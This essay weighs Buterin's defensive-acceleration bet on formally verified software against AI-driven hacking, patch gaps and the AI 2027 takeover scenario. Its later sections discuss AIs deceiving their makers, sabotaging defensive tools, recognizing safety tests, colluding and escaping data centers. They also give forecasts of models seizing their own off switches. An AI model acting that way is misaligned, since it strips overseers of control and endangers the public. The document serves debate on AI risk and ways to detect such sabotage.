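GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, without human help. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and that the institute had expected the network to hold for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. With only 12 runs, its true success rate could be as low as about 78 percent, which is still high.

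Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security staff were watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the model a head start. Even so, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

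Zero Energy is evidence that following today's best practices will not be enough. It is weaker evidence against Buterin's bet, which concerns the secure core. An evaluator could test such a core directly by giving the model full control of one partition of an seL4 system and asking it to reach another, as DARPA's red team tried to do with the helicopter.

The institute could also repair every route the models found and run the same models again. If the models failed after two or three rounds of repair, the flaws they could find would be running out. If they still found new routes in the tenth round, the spending view of security would look much stronger.

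Evaluators are also tracking how far such abilities have spread. In July the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a Chinese model. It uses ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model a known vulnerability and tests whether it can build a complete exploit. Attackers do this work once a fix is public, so repeating the test with each new model would show how much time defenders have to install patches.

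### The pattern to look for

Since Buterin expects a difficult transition, a record number of CVE entries or a shorter time to exploitation in 2027 would fit both his view and his critics'. The following signs would separate them better, provided that people measure them on the software he wants in the secure core:

| What to measure | If the bet is working | If it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that one fixed model finds in successive releases | Falls close to zero | Stays level or rises |
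| Old flaws that each stronger model uncovers | Fewer with each generation | As many as before |
| Outside reports that the maker had already found | A growing majority | A small share |
| Labor and computing needed for a full chain | Starts rising again | Keeps falling |
| Cost of a year's secret access to a phone | Rises, or sellers give up | Falls |
| Break-ins through verified kernels | Very rare, and outside the proofs' assumptions | Repeated |

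The second measure is the most important, since the bet depends on at least two or three generations of stronger models finding almost nothing. At the 2026 pace of model releases, that might take only a couple of years. If models released in 2029 were still finding dozens of exploitable flaws in kernels that developers had searched and partly verified since 2026, it would be hard to keep calling the danger transitional.

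The price and chain measures are best read together, because either can mislead alone. Exploits that are cheap, quick to build and long-lasting would be strong evidence against Buterin's view. Cheap exploits that stop working within days would be much weaker evidence, especially if buyers were also spending more each year to keep their access.

A split result is quite possible, with phones and kernels becoming very hard to exploit while edge devices and old websites remain easy. That would fit Buterin's prediction of a secure core with an insecure edge, but it would do little to help a company whose firewall was still easy to exploit. Browser makers could start on the first measure now, since they have all their old releases and can keep running the same model on new ones.

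## What the bet requires of maintainers, companies and governments

A kernel or browser that has become very hard to exploit protects only the people who run it. If a volunteer repairs the 64-byte buffer flaw in a small networking library, attackers can read the repair on the first day. A router that uses the library stays vulnerable until its maker copies the new version into its own software, tests it on every model it sells and publishes an update, and the owner installs it.

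Most owners depend on many such libraries. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025) reports that the average program running in the cloud has more than 500 dependencies, many of them maintained by unpaid volunteers. If each one needs a security fix every two years, the owner has roughly 250 to install each year, or about five a week.

### How long the patch gap lasts

Verizon's 2025 breach study found that organizations fully fixed only about 54 percent of the vulnerabilities it tracked in edge devices, such as firewalls, over the year, and that the median fix took 32 days. Mandiant found that the average time from disclosure to the first attack was five days in 2023.

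The two companies counted different flaws, so combining their figures gives only a rough sense of scale. If the same share of the remaining owners install a fix each day, and half have done so by day 32, about 90 percent are still exposed on day five. For 90 percent to be protected by day five, half would have to install the fix within a day and a half.

A joint report from three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concludes that organizations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, according to CyberScoop.

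AI can write a patch in under an hour, but the 32-day delay comes after that. Owners wait because an update may break something they rely on, and the high share of faulty AI patches gives them another reason to wait. Phones and browsers largely avoid the delay by updating themselves. That works well, but whoever controls the update service can change the software on every machine at once. This is awkward for d/acc, because the quickest way to close the patch gap is to trust a central authority.

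Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that defenders will gain the advantage in new software, because developers will have AI tools that find and fix flaws as they write code. It predicts that delayed patches and old code will make existing commercial and open-source programs harder to defend.

### Machines that nobody updates

The operator of a water plant may have to stop the pumps to update a controller and then retest the whole process, so many operators would rather leave a working controller alone. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on which software to verify, notes that organizations with strict uptime requirements can be extremely conservative about even critical patches.

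In other cases there is no patch to install. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had removed malware from hundreds of American routers. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group the department links to the Chinese government, was using them to hide its attacks on critical infrastructure. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates from their makers. DARPA names the same group as a threat to the US military's aging computers, some of which follow security standards that are up to 30 years old.

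DARPA pays for research on such systems. Its Assured Micropatching programme aims to repair compiled programs whose source code the owner may no longer have. Its other projects have produced tools that take a description of a data format and generate a memory-safe parser, the part of a program that reads incoming data. An engineer could put a small computer with such a parser in front of an old pump controller. The computer would drop an overlong message of 3,000 bytes, or an order to run the pump at 5,000 percent of its top speed, but it would still pass on a properly formed order to stop the pump, even from an attacker.

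Replacing old software with software proven correct is harder when nobody can say exactly what the old software does. Banks and governments still run many programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. Every vendor added its own extensions, and researchers who tried to define the language mathematically in the 1990s said their definition covered 40 percent of it. AI can translate a COBOL program into a modern language, but without a mathematical definition of COBOL, nobody can prove that the two versions behave the same way.

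### What a bug report costs a volunteer

curl, the tool for transferring data, shows what happens to a small team when reports become almost free to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, used to pay for reports of real vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes him on one week in January 2026, when seven reports arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, and dealing with them took a good while, but none turned out to be a vulnerability.

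Stenberg had tried several remedies by then. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he added a box where reporters had to say whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned people who used it, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. He stopped the payments at the end of January.

Stenberg blames people's incentives more than AI, and simple arithmetic supports his view. Suppose a report costs $1 in AI use and has a 1 in 200 chance of earning a $1,000 reward. Each report earns the sender $5 on average, so sending 200 of them is profitable. If each takes an hour to check, the volunteers spend 200 hours, on average, to learn of one flaw.

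Ending the rewards solved only part of the problem. In *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Stenberg reports that the junk has stopped, but that since March curl has received more reports than before, and better ones. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* records that he already knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A correct report takes more of a volunteer's time than a false one, because somebody has to write the fix, release it and warn users. Stenberg can hardly ignore correct reports, since he estimates on daniel.haxx.se that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations.

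The people who run the models could check the findings before reporting them. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of raw AI findings and privately sent six open-source projects 99 checked reports. Each project still had about 16 reports to deal with on average.

Most of the help offered to maintainers is software. Anthropic gives up to 10,000 of them its $200-a-month plan free for six months. *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026) lists the conditions, which are 5,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) or a million monthly downloads from npm, the main store of JavaScript packages. These thresholds favor popular projects over obscure ones that others depend on, although Anthropic invites maintainers of the obscure ones to apply anyway.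 OpenAI's rival offer has looser conditions, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic and OpenAI are battling for the best open source maintainers*, but it is also temporary.

Cash for maintainers is scarcer than model credits. Project Glasswing came with $4 million in cash, of which Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two security programmes through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. At $150,000 each, $4 million would employ about 27 maintainers for a year. In August Anthropic added $35 million in model credits for open-source security. The Next Web (2026) objected that "credits are not maintainers", since they help only projects that already have people to use them.

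GitHub's fund pays cash and provides three weeks of training, and it had supported 71 projects by August 2025. GitHub says the projects significantly improved their security. Without a comparison to similar projects that received nothing, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the fund caused. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has used public money in a similar way since 2022, and curl was among the first projects it paid.

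### Who gets the strongest bug finders

Buterin's equilibrium needs developers everywhere to have bug finders about as good as the attackers'. In 2026 the AI companies gave their strongest ones to chosen defenders first. Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organizations, mostly large technology companies | Direct use for defensive work |
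| 2 June | 150 more, including power, water and healthcare providers | Direct use |
| 21 August | Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | A scanner that reports flaws and suggests patches |
| 6 October | Security professionals who apply and qualify | Three tiers, with fewer restrictions for vetted users |

The organizations that joined in June came from 15 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly received access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that others had spent two months lobbying for access. OpenAI also vets the researchers and organizations that want its less restricted models.

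Anthropic is holding back mainly because nobody can yet build a filter that is both strong and precise. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that, to the company's knowledge, no developer has safeguards robust enough for general release. Filtering is difficult because an attacker would ask for much the same thing as a defender, such as Mozilla's test cases for suspected flaws. Anthropic also expects cheap models with similar abilities soon, so it sees the restriction as a way to give defenders time. Its own experience supports some caution, since it disclosed in July that three of its models had reached real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

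The argument against restricting Mythos is that doing so may not keep much from attackers. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, to be comparable to Mythos. The company Aisle also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. Schneier suspects that Anthropic presented as a virtue a restriction it needed anyway, because Mythos is very expensive to run.

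Aisle's result is weaker evidence than the comparison with GPT-5.5, because a flaw is much easier to find once someone has announced it. If the comparison is right, the chosen defenders had less than two months before attackers could buy something similar. That might be enough time for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws, but not for a water company to install the repairs.

Not all opponents of d/acc favor closed models. While criticizing the takeover scenario from the group Kokotajlo leads, Buterin warned that an "open source bad" mentality becomes riskier in a world with powerful AI. Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with that warning in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

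The August arrangement is a compromise. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a patch or an alert. A person has to approve each patch. The arrangement gives companies without security experts something they can use, but a dishonest customer can learn from a list of flaws where to attack. The scanner is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone could copy an open-source library into a private project and scan it there.

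### Why small organizations come last

Anthropic chose partners for their reach, and estimated that a major attack on most of the June group could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to share a scarce tool, but it puts a village clinic behind organizations that already had the best defenses. The clinic also has nobody who would qualify as a security professional in October. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* calls for even distribution, and says advanced security tools have been a luxury for organizations with large budgets.

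The delay is more dangerous for small organizations than it used to be. Suppose a clinic's records are worth $2,000 to a criminal and breaking in takes $5,000 of skilled labor. Nobody will bother, however insecure the clinic's software is. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to $500, the clinic becomes a target without having changed anything. Average security across the economy could still improve, because large companies would be much safer.

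The clinic will probably get its protection through products it already buys. Anthropic is working with security companies to run Mythos behind their tools, so customers see only the results. Whether this protection reaches the clinic depends on whether its suppliers have a reason to pay for it.

### Security that buyers cannot see

Suppose two companies sell similar routers for $50, and one spends $8 per router on five years of security updates. Shoppers can't tell which router is safer, so few will pay $58 for the one with updates. The careful company has to accept a lower profit or stop the updates. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars with faults only the seller knows. The incentive to provide security is weaker still for routers because attackers often use a hijacked router against somebody else, and its owner may never notice.

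The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes every company bear the $8. It applies to almost all products with software in them that companies sell in the EU, and takes effect in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.
- From 11 December 2027, new products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Manufacturers must supply security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, which normally means at least five years. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

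The Act also requires regular testing, because a company might otherwise avoid learning about flaws by not looking for them. The Next Web reports that open-source stewards, such as foundations that support widely used projects, must keep a security policy, report exploited flaws and cooperate with the authorities, but face no penalties.

The reporting rule has been in force for less than three months, which is too short to measure any effect. The update rule should do more for Buterin's bet, but it mostly exempts products on sale before December 2027, so the ten-year-old controller at the water plant will stay as it is.

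Liability lets victims recover their losses after the damage is done. A revised EU directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was negligent. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A missing security update can count as a defect. But only individuals can claim, so a hospital that loses a week's work to an attack would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

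In the United States, official pressure has mostly been advice. In October 2024 the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI urged companies that make software for critical infrastructure to publish plans by 1 January 2026 for removing memory-safety flaws. The advice is voluntary, and publishing a plan doesn't show that a company has carried it out. But the advice has better evidence behind it than the other measures, because Android's record shows how much the number of such flaws can fall when a company switches to memory-safe programming languages.

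### Which code to verify first

Unlike goods in a market for lemons, open-source libraries often have no seller who could be made to pay for flaws. Suppose flaws in one library cost each of 1,000 companies $5,000 a year on average, and verifying it would cost $500,000. Together, the companies would recover the money in about five weeks. No company would recover it alone, so each waits for another to pay.

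*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that public and charitable funders start with five widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. It scales up from seL4, rounded to 10,000 lines, and assumes that effort grows with the square of the size:

person-years = 20 × (lines / 10,000)²

| Program | What it does | Lines | Person-years without AI | If AI makes the work 10 times faster | If 100 times |
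|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Isolates customers' programs in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| zlib | Compresses data | 55,000 | 605 | 61 | 6 |
| libcurl | Transfers data, and is the core of curl | 149,000 | 4,440 | 444 | 44 |
| KVM | Runs virtual machines on Linux | 150,000 | 4,500 | 450 | 45 |
| SQLite | Stores data in phones and browsers | 156,000 | 4,867 | 487 | 49 |

The estimate relies on a single project and leaves out the cost of writing specifications. The essay forecast that AI would make the work three to ten times faster over the next few years, unless somebody made a major effort. That already looks too low, because DeepMind's agents did at least 20 person-years of proof on Signal's code in four weeks. That is about 260 times faster than one person working alone, though the computing also cost money. Claude's proof about the Linux kernel's zlib also gives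 one of the five a head start.

Firecracker and KVM are the best places to begin formal verification, because Buterin's insecure edge needs strong isolation. If KVM's isolation holds, an attacker who exploits a flaw in a program inside one virtual machine can't reach the others on the same host. The argument for libcurl is that it has thirty billion installations, many of them in devices without such isolation. But it changes often, so somebody would have to keep repairing its proofs.

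A proof about a new program helps nobody if people keep using the old one. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified version of the software that encrypts web connections. Few people adopted it, partly because its functions differ from those of the popular OpenSSL, so programmers would have had to rewrite their applications. Firefox's developers hesitated over HACL* because its generated code did not follow their style. Anthropic and Theorem proved properties of the existing code instead, so users don't have to switch. Theorem has since offered free help to open-source projects, but volunteers still have to decide which properties to prove.

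### Attackers who log in

Verizon's 2025 study found that people played a part in about 60 percent of breaches, for example by making a mistake or falling for a trick. Proofs about code don't stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password.

Better login methods remove some of this risk. With a passkey, a device holds a secret key and signs a one-time challenge together with the website's address. If a criminal lures an employee to a fake site, the device signs the fake address and the real site rejects the signature, so the attack fails even if the employee is completely fooled. But a criminal may instead persuade the help desk to register a new device.

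Proofs can rule out some mistakes in settings. A company can write down a rule, such as "no computer in the office can send commands to the pumps", and have software check it against every possible route through its network. Amazon already uses this kind of reasoning to warn its cloud customers when their access rules would let in outsiders. But such a check would have caught KelpDAO's single verifier only if somebody had written a rule against it.

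For everything else, Buterin proposes containment, which means giving each program and each person as little power as possible. A common example is requiring two people to approve a payment. If a criminal has a 10 percent chance of deceiving either one, and the two decide independently, the chance of deceiving both is 1 percent. If both rely on the same compromised screen, as Bybit's employees did, the chance is close to 10 percent again. The rule therefore adds little protection unless the second approver checks the payment on a separate device.

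Limits on how much ordinary accounts can read also help. Suppose a hospital has 500,000 patient records and a doctor needs about 20 a day. With a limit of 40 a day, a thief who uses the doctor's account for a month can read at most 1,200 records instead of all of them. Doctors in an emergency will sometimes need more, so the hospital has to provide a way around the limit, and the thief can try to talk somebody into using it.

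## The dispute with writers of AI takeover scenarios

An attacker with a valid login is also the main danger in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the takeover scenario that Buterin answered in July 2025. In the worse of its two endings, an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended kills almost everyone in 2030. It breaks into few systems because people keep giving it control.

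### How much of the takeover depends on hacking

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By February 2027 OpenBrain's model Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once, faster than defenders can respond.

The biggest break-in is the theft of Agent-2 by Chinese spies. They use an insider's administrator login to get into about 25 servers and a side channel to get the keys that encrypt the model. They then copy about 4 percent of the 3-terabyte file from each server, slowly enough to avoid a spike in the data center's traffic, and finish in under two hours. The theft keeps China close behind, and a committee of company and government representatives, afraid of losing the lead, later votes 6 to 4 to keep using a model that the safety team distrusts. Verified software would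 probably not have prevented the theft, since proofs seldom cover side channels and don't stop someone with a legitimate password.

Defenders do better in the next exchange. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but China has cut the company's main site off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage.

In "AI 2027", Agent-4, the model that turns against its makers, has no reason to escape because OpenBrain has already put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity and of designing its successor. It makes that successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. Agent-5 wins over officials with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. "AI 2027" says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. The US military gives Agent-5 a growing role, and Agent-5 strikes a secret bargain with DeepCent's AI. Their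 joint replacement, Consensus-1, builds a robot economy and then releases biological weapons.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates how good the AIs are at hacking. Dean measures this with a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, counted in hours of work for a top team of five people. These are the forecasts for OpenBrain's best model:

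| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Chance it could secretly control some of its own computers | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Chance it could control a whole cluster, including the off switch | under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance it could copy itself out of the data center | under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |
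| Slowdown it could inflict on DeepCent's research | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |

The last horizon is more than a century of full-time work for the team. The odds of escape are informed guesses, based on a poll of about ten security professionals that Dean then adjusted by judgment. The forecast for December 2026 already looks cautious, because GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the UK institute's hardest test network in every run they completed, although nobody was defending it.

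Dean tentatively expects both countries to approach a "defense favoured limit" during 2028, which is close to where Buterin thinks software security will end up. That is too late in the scenario, where December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. By 2028 Agent-5 runs OpenBrain's data centers. Secure software protects whoever is running it, so securing those machines would make it harder for people to shut Agent-5 down.

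The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, added in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) that governments would become alarmed about AI hacking before AI-enabled biological weapons, and would respond by restricting open models. That fits 2026 fairly well, since Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking skill. Alexander also expected open models to stay a year or two behind the leaders. In the scenario, reaching superintelligence takes only about that long, so open models arrive too late to act as a check on it. This directly challenges Buterin, who relies on widely available models to keep the two sides roughly level.

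### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay the same. The scenario's own graphics show cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can put air filters and virus detectors into buildings, which would make a surprise biological attack much less likely to succeed.

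Buterin reasons the same way about software. In the scenario, 100 million superintelligent AI copies think at 2,400 times human speed. He says that if they can't write code without the flaws that let an attacker seize a critical system, people should doubt that superintelligence is anywhere near as powerful as the writers imagine.

The calculation supports him. Those copies would do 240 billion hours of work every hour, or about 136 million person-years. The most pessimistic estimate for verifying a 30-million-line operating system was 131 million person-years, so the copies would finish in about an hour if they could divide the work perfectly. They couldn't, but even if they wasted 99.9 percent of their effort, they would need only about six weeks.

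Buterin then lists three conditions for defenses to hold against Consensus-1:

1. Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defenses and switch them off at once.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defense.

He thinks pessimists are wrong to treat the second and third as hopeless. For the third, he proposes AI assistants that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. He is less sure of the first, which he says depends on whether governments rely on one supplier for their security or choose locally developed, open-source technology.

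The defenses need all three conditions, so an attacker has to break only one. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be 51 percent. Perfectly secure software would guarantee the second condition but raise the overall chance only to 64 percent. The AIs in the scenario win mainly through trust and military power, which threaten the first and third conditions.

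To meet the second condition, Buterin needs only enough separate places to hold out that a complete takeover fails. He expects the risk of partial failure to deter an AI that already holds a strong position. A contributor to the forum discussion *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* argues that hardening has to be nearly perfect, because a very capable AI will attack whatever nobody has hardened. That is right if defenders must keep the AI out of every system, but Buterin's argument allows for some being compromised.

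The AIs in the scenario respond to such risks by waiting. Agent-5 passes up an early coup because people could probably still shut it down, and Consensus-1 delays its betrayal while it gathers more power. This deterrence gives people more time, but they need to use it to reduce the AI's advantage.

### Who would write the secure code

Kokotajlo posted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong with his own comments, and several other writers on AI risk joined the discussion. Abram Demski's objection bears most directly on software. In the scenario, the defensive tools would come from AI, and all the best AIs are allied. If a tool stood in the way of their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski added that having more AI companies might not help, because they would train their models on similar data with similar methods.

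Buterin's arithmetic doesn't resolve this, since the 100 million copies work against the defenders. But software has an advantage over air filters and vaccines, because a proof lets people accept work from a source they don't trust. An AI that hides a back door in a kernel can't prove that the kernel meets its specification, unless the specification allows the back door or the proof checker is faulty.

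Thane Ruthenis doubted that people could rely on such checks against a superintelligence. He was discussing whether humans could strike a bargain with a misaligned AI and use tools it supplied to check that it complied. He argued that even mathematically verifiable tools would fail, because the AI would design them to exploit bugs in the proof checker or predictable mistakes in how people understand the result.

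People can reduce the first danger by not using a checker supplied by the AI. Lean's kernel is small and has several independent versions, so a false proof would have to pass all of them. If each of three versions had a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that the AI could exploit, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three had one would be 1 in 1,000. The checkers would still run on hardware, which Buterin says must also meet much higher standards. He wants makers of critical chips to design their production so that others can verify the result.

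The danger that people will misread the result is greater. A wrong constant stayed in libcrux's specification for 18 months even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone. If an AI wrote a 26,000-line specification and deliberately included one bad line, that line would be much more likely to survive than an honest mistake.

An AI could also do the work badly. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, suggested a test in which the company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and has human experts draw up their own list. If the experts think of an excellent project that the AI left out, the company has some evidence of sabotage and can train the AI not to do it again.

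Kokotajlo thought OpenBrain's AIs could get away with ostentatiously funding all sorts of defensive projects except the ones that would stop them. He compared them to OpenAI, which could invest in better ways of governing itself but faces little public pressure to do so because people don't agree on what it should be doing. Lukas Finnveden replied that OpenBrain's staff have far more power over their AIs than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted the AIs and wanted the defenses.

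For bug finding, a company could run a more precise test than Davidson's by planting known flaws in its own code, as DARPA did for its contest, and checking whether the AI reports them. Agent-4 recognizes its safety tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily tasks, so the flaws would have to be well hidden in ordinary work.

### Armies, head starts and alliances

Secure code doesn't answer the other objections. Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's three conditions might prevent a sudden, total victory, but not that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. Even if France's power grid resisted superintelligent hacking, he wrote, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

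Finnveden considered whether the United States could avoid a single AI-controlled army by having different companies' AIs run different units. He thought it possible, but worried that all the AIs might be misaligned and work together to overthrow people and share the gains. A verified kernel in every drone wouldn't prevent this, because each drone would be obeying the AI that legitimately commands it.

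Davidson asked why the AIs would side with one another instead of with people. One AI could expose the others in return for a reward. People can also use courts and contracts to make their offers credible, while an AI plotting to break the law would struggle to make credible promises. Finnveden agreed that people should try to make such offers. But he thought it less than 50 percent likely that they would offer enough, even if offering a large share of future resources would prevent a takeover. He also expected that once AIs were capable enough, people would no longer be able to judge which one was telling the truth.

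They also disagreed about how much a head start matters. Kokotajlo thought a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose, and that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson answered that six months matters little when installing physical defenses or carrying out a takeover takes years.

Davidson's point is weaker for software, which an attacker can reach without building anything physical. Both Astra models took over the UK institute's network, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A defender one generation behind could therefore lose everything an attacker can reach online, although it might still have years to prepare for a robot army.

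Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, doubted that defenders would act early enough even where they could. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began encouraging them. Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample, since defenders got Mythos before the public did. But vulnerabilities were found much faster than they were fixed, which supports Yudkowsky's wider point that having the means to defend isn't enough.

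Kokotajlo conceded that slower AI progress would leave more room for defensive technology, that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier, and that people shouldn't assume that building one dominant, well-behaved AI is the only way forward. He also expected a real conflict to be messier than the one in the scenario. But he still wanted the most powerful AI at any time to be trustworthy, and thought people could tolerate bad behavior only from weaker ones. When Buterin recommended that people "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves, Kokotajlo answered that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible.

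### The scenario Kokotajlo asked for

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story in three to five pages. He asked him to explain which defensive technologies people could start on now, where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and how the misaligned AIs fail to take over by about 2035 even though leaders trust them, or why they never win that trust. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the tools for resisting persuasion. He argued that nobody could build them before 2028, and that by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

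The closest thing to an answer to Kokotajlo's test is a d/acc scenario that runs to 2035, one of two published by the non-profit Foresight Institute. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing experts, and Buterin contributed. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers them as starting points for critique, "not predictions or endorsements". Petrini and Erkers aimed to make each future plausible under particular conditions, and the Foresight Institute presents both as results of people's choices about which systems to build. Kokotajlo's test is harsher because people have already made the worst choice, trusting a deceptive AI, and the defenses have to work anyway.

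Another scenario, *An Alternate History of the Future, 2025-2040*, does describe a world that secures its software, with AI agents constantly patching every program that has internet access. But first Amazon, Google and Microsoft move all online services, including those of banks and governments, into their own clouds, because only they can protect them. That would close the patch gap but give three companies power over everything online. An AI that gained control of those companies' patching agents would also not need to hack anyone else, so this future would fail both Buterin's first and second conditions.

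### How both sides moved in 2026

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, which recommends a course of action, Plan A, instead of making a forecast. The group now expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive, and Plan A would delay it to 2040. *AI 2027*'s writers had said all along that 2027 was only the most likely year and that their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo wished he had taken a colleague's advice to put 2028 in that scenario's title.

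Under Plan A, the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centers. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group thinks inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group assumes each country hides the remaining 1.5 percent for a secret military AI, which would take more than a decade to become decisive.

Several parts of Plan A are close to d/acc. Its aims include more openness from AI companies and the spread of power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Everyone would have access to AIs up to a rising limit of ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a small share of the resulting economic growth goes to "defensive acceleration". Buterin had written in 2025 that the least intrusive way to slow dangerous AI was probably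 a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and that the hardware security needed for defense would also help verify such a treaty. He insisted that the military get no exemption, and such an exemption is the weak point that the hidden 1.5 percent represents.

Plan A also depends on secure computing. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause AI development once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment, the problem of making AIs reliably want what people intend. These AIs might be untrustworthy, so the plan keeps them in guarded data centers with connections so slow that stealing a model would take decades. For the theft of a 5-terabyte model to take 20 years, the connection would have to be limited to about 8 kilobytes a second.

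A device that enforces such a limit is a good candidate for formal verification, because its specification is one line and its code could be tiny. But 8 kilobytes a second is only about 2,000 tokens a second, far too little to serve the public, so publicly available AIs would need other safeguards. Alexander says none of the plan's controls would contain a superintelligence.

In its introduction to a podcast with Kokotajlo, Lawfare reports that he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. Davidson worries that the plan would build up a huge stock of chips that someone could use for dangerous training if the agreement collapsed.

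By May 2026 Buterin had narrowed his claim about software to the secure core. This makes his second condition harder to meet, because a city's sensors and drones would now have to be part of the core. If the city bought ordinary ones, Consensus-1 could probably switch them off.

He has also become more outspoken about AIs that act autonomously. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that in February he criticized a developer's AI agent for "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. According to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin says AI vibe coding prototyped the 2030 Ethereum plan*, he urged developers to use the gains from AI coding for testing, formal verification and multiple implementations. TodayOnChain reports that he also wants people to run language models and check results on their own machines, which would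 give them the loyal assistants that his third condition requires.

Plan A's best case takes formal verification further than Buterin does. Researchers would replace today's AIs with more mathematical systems and prove that these are aligned, or at least that they accept correction. They would then have to specify what people want from an AI, which is much harder than specifying what a kernel should do.
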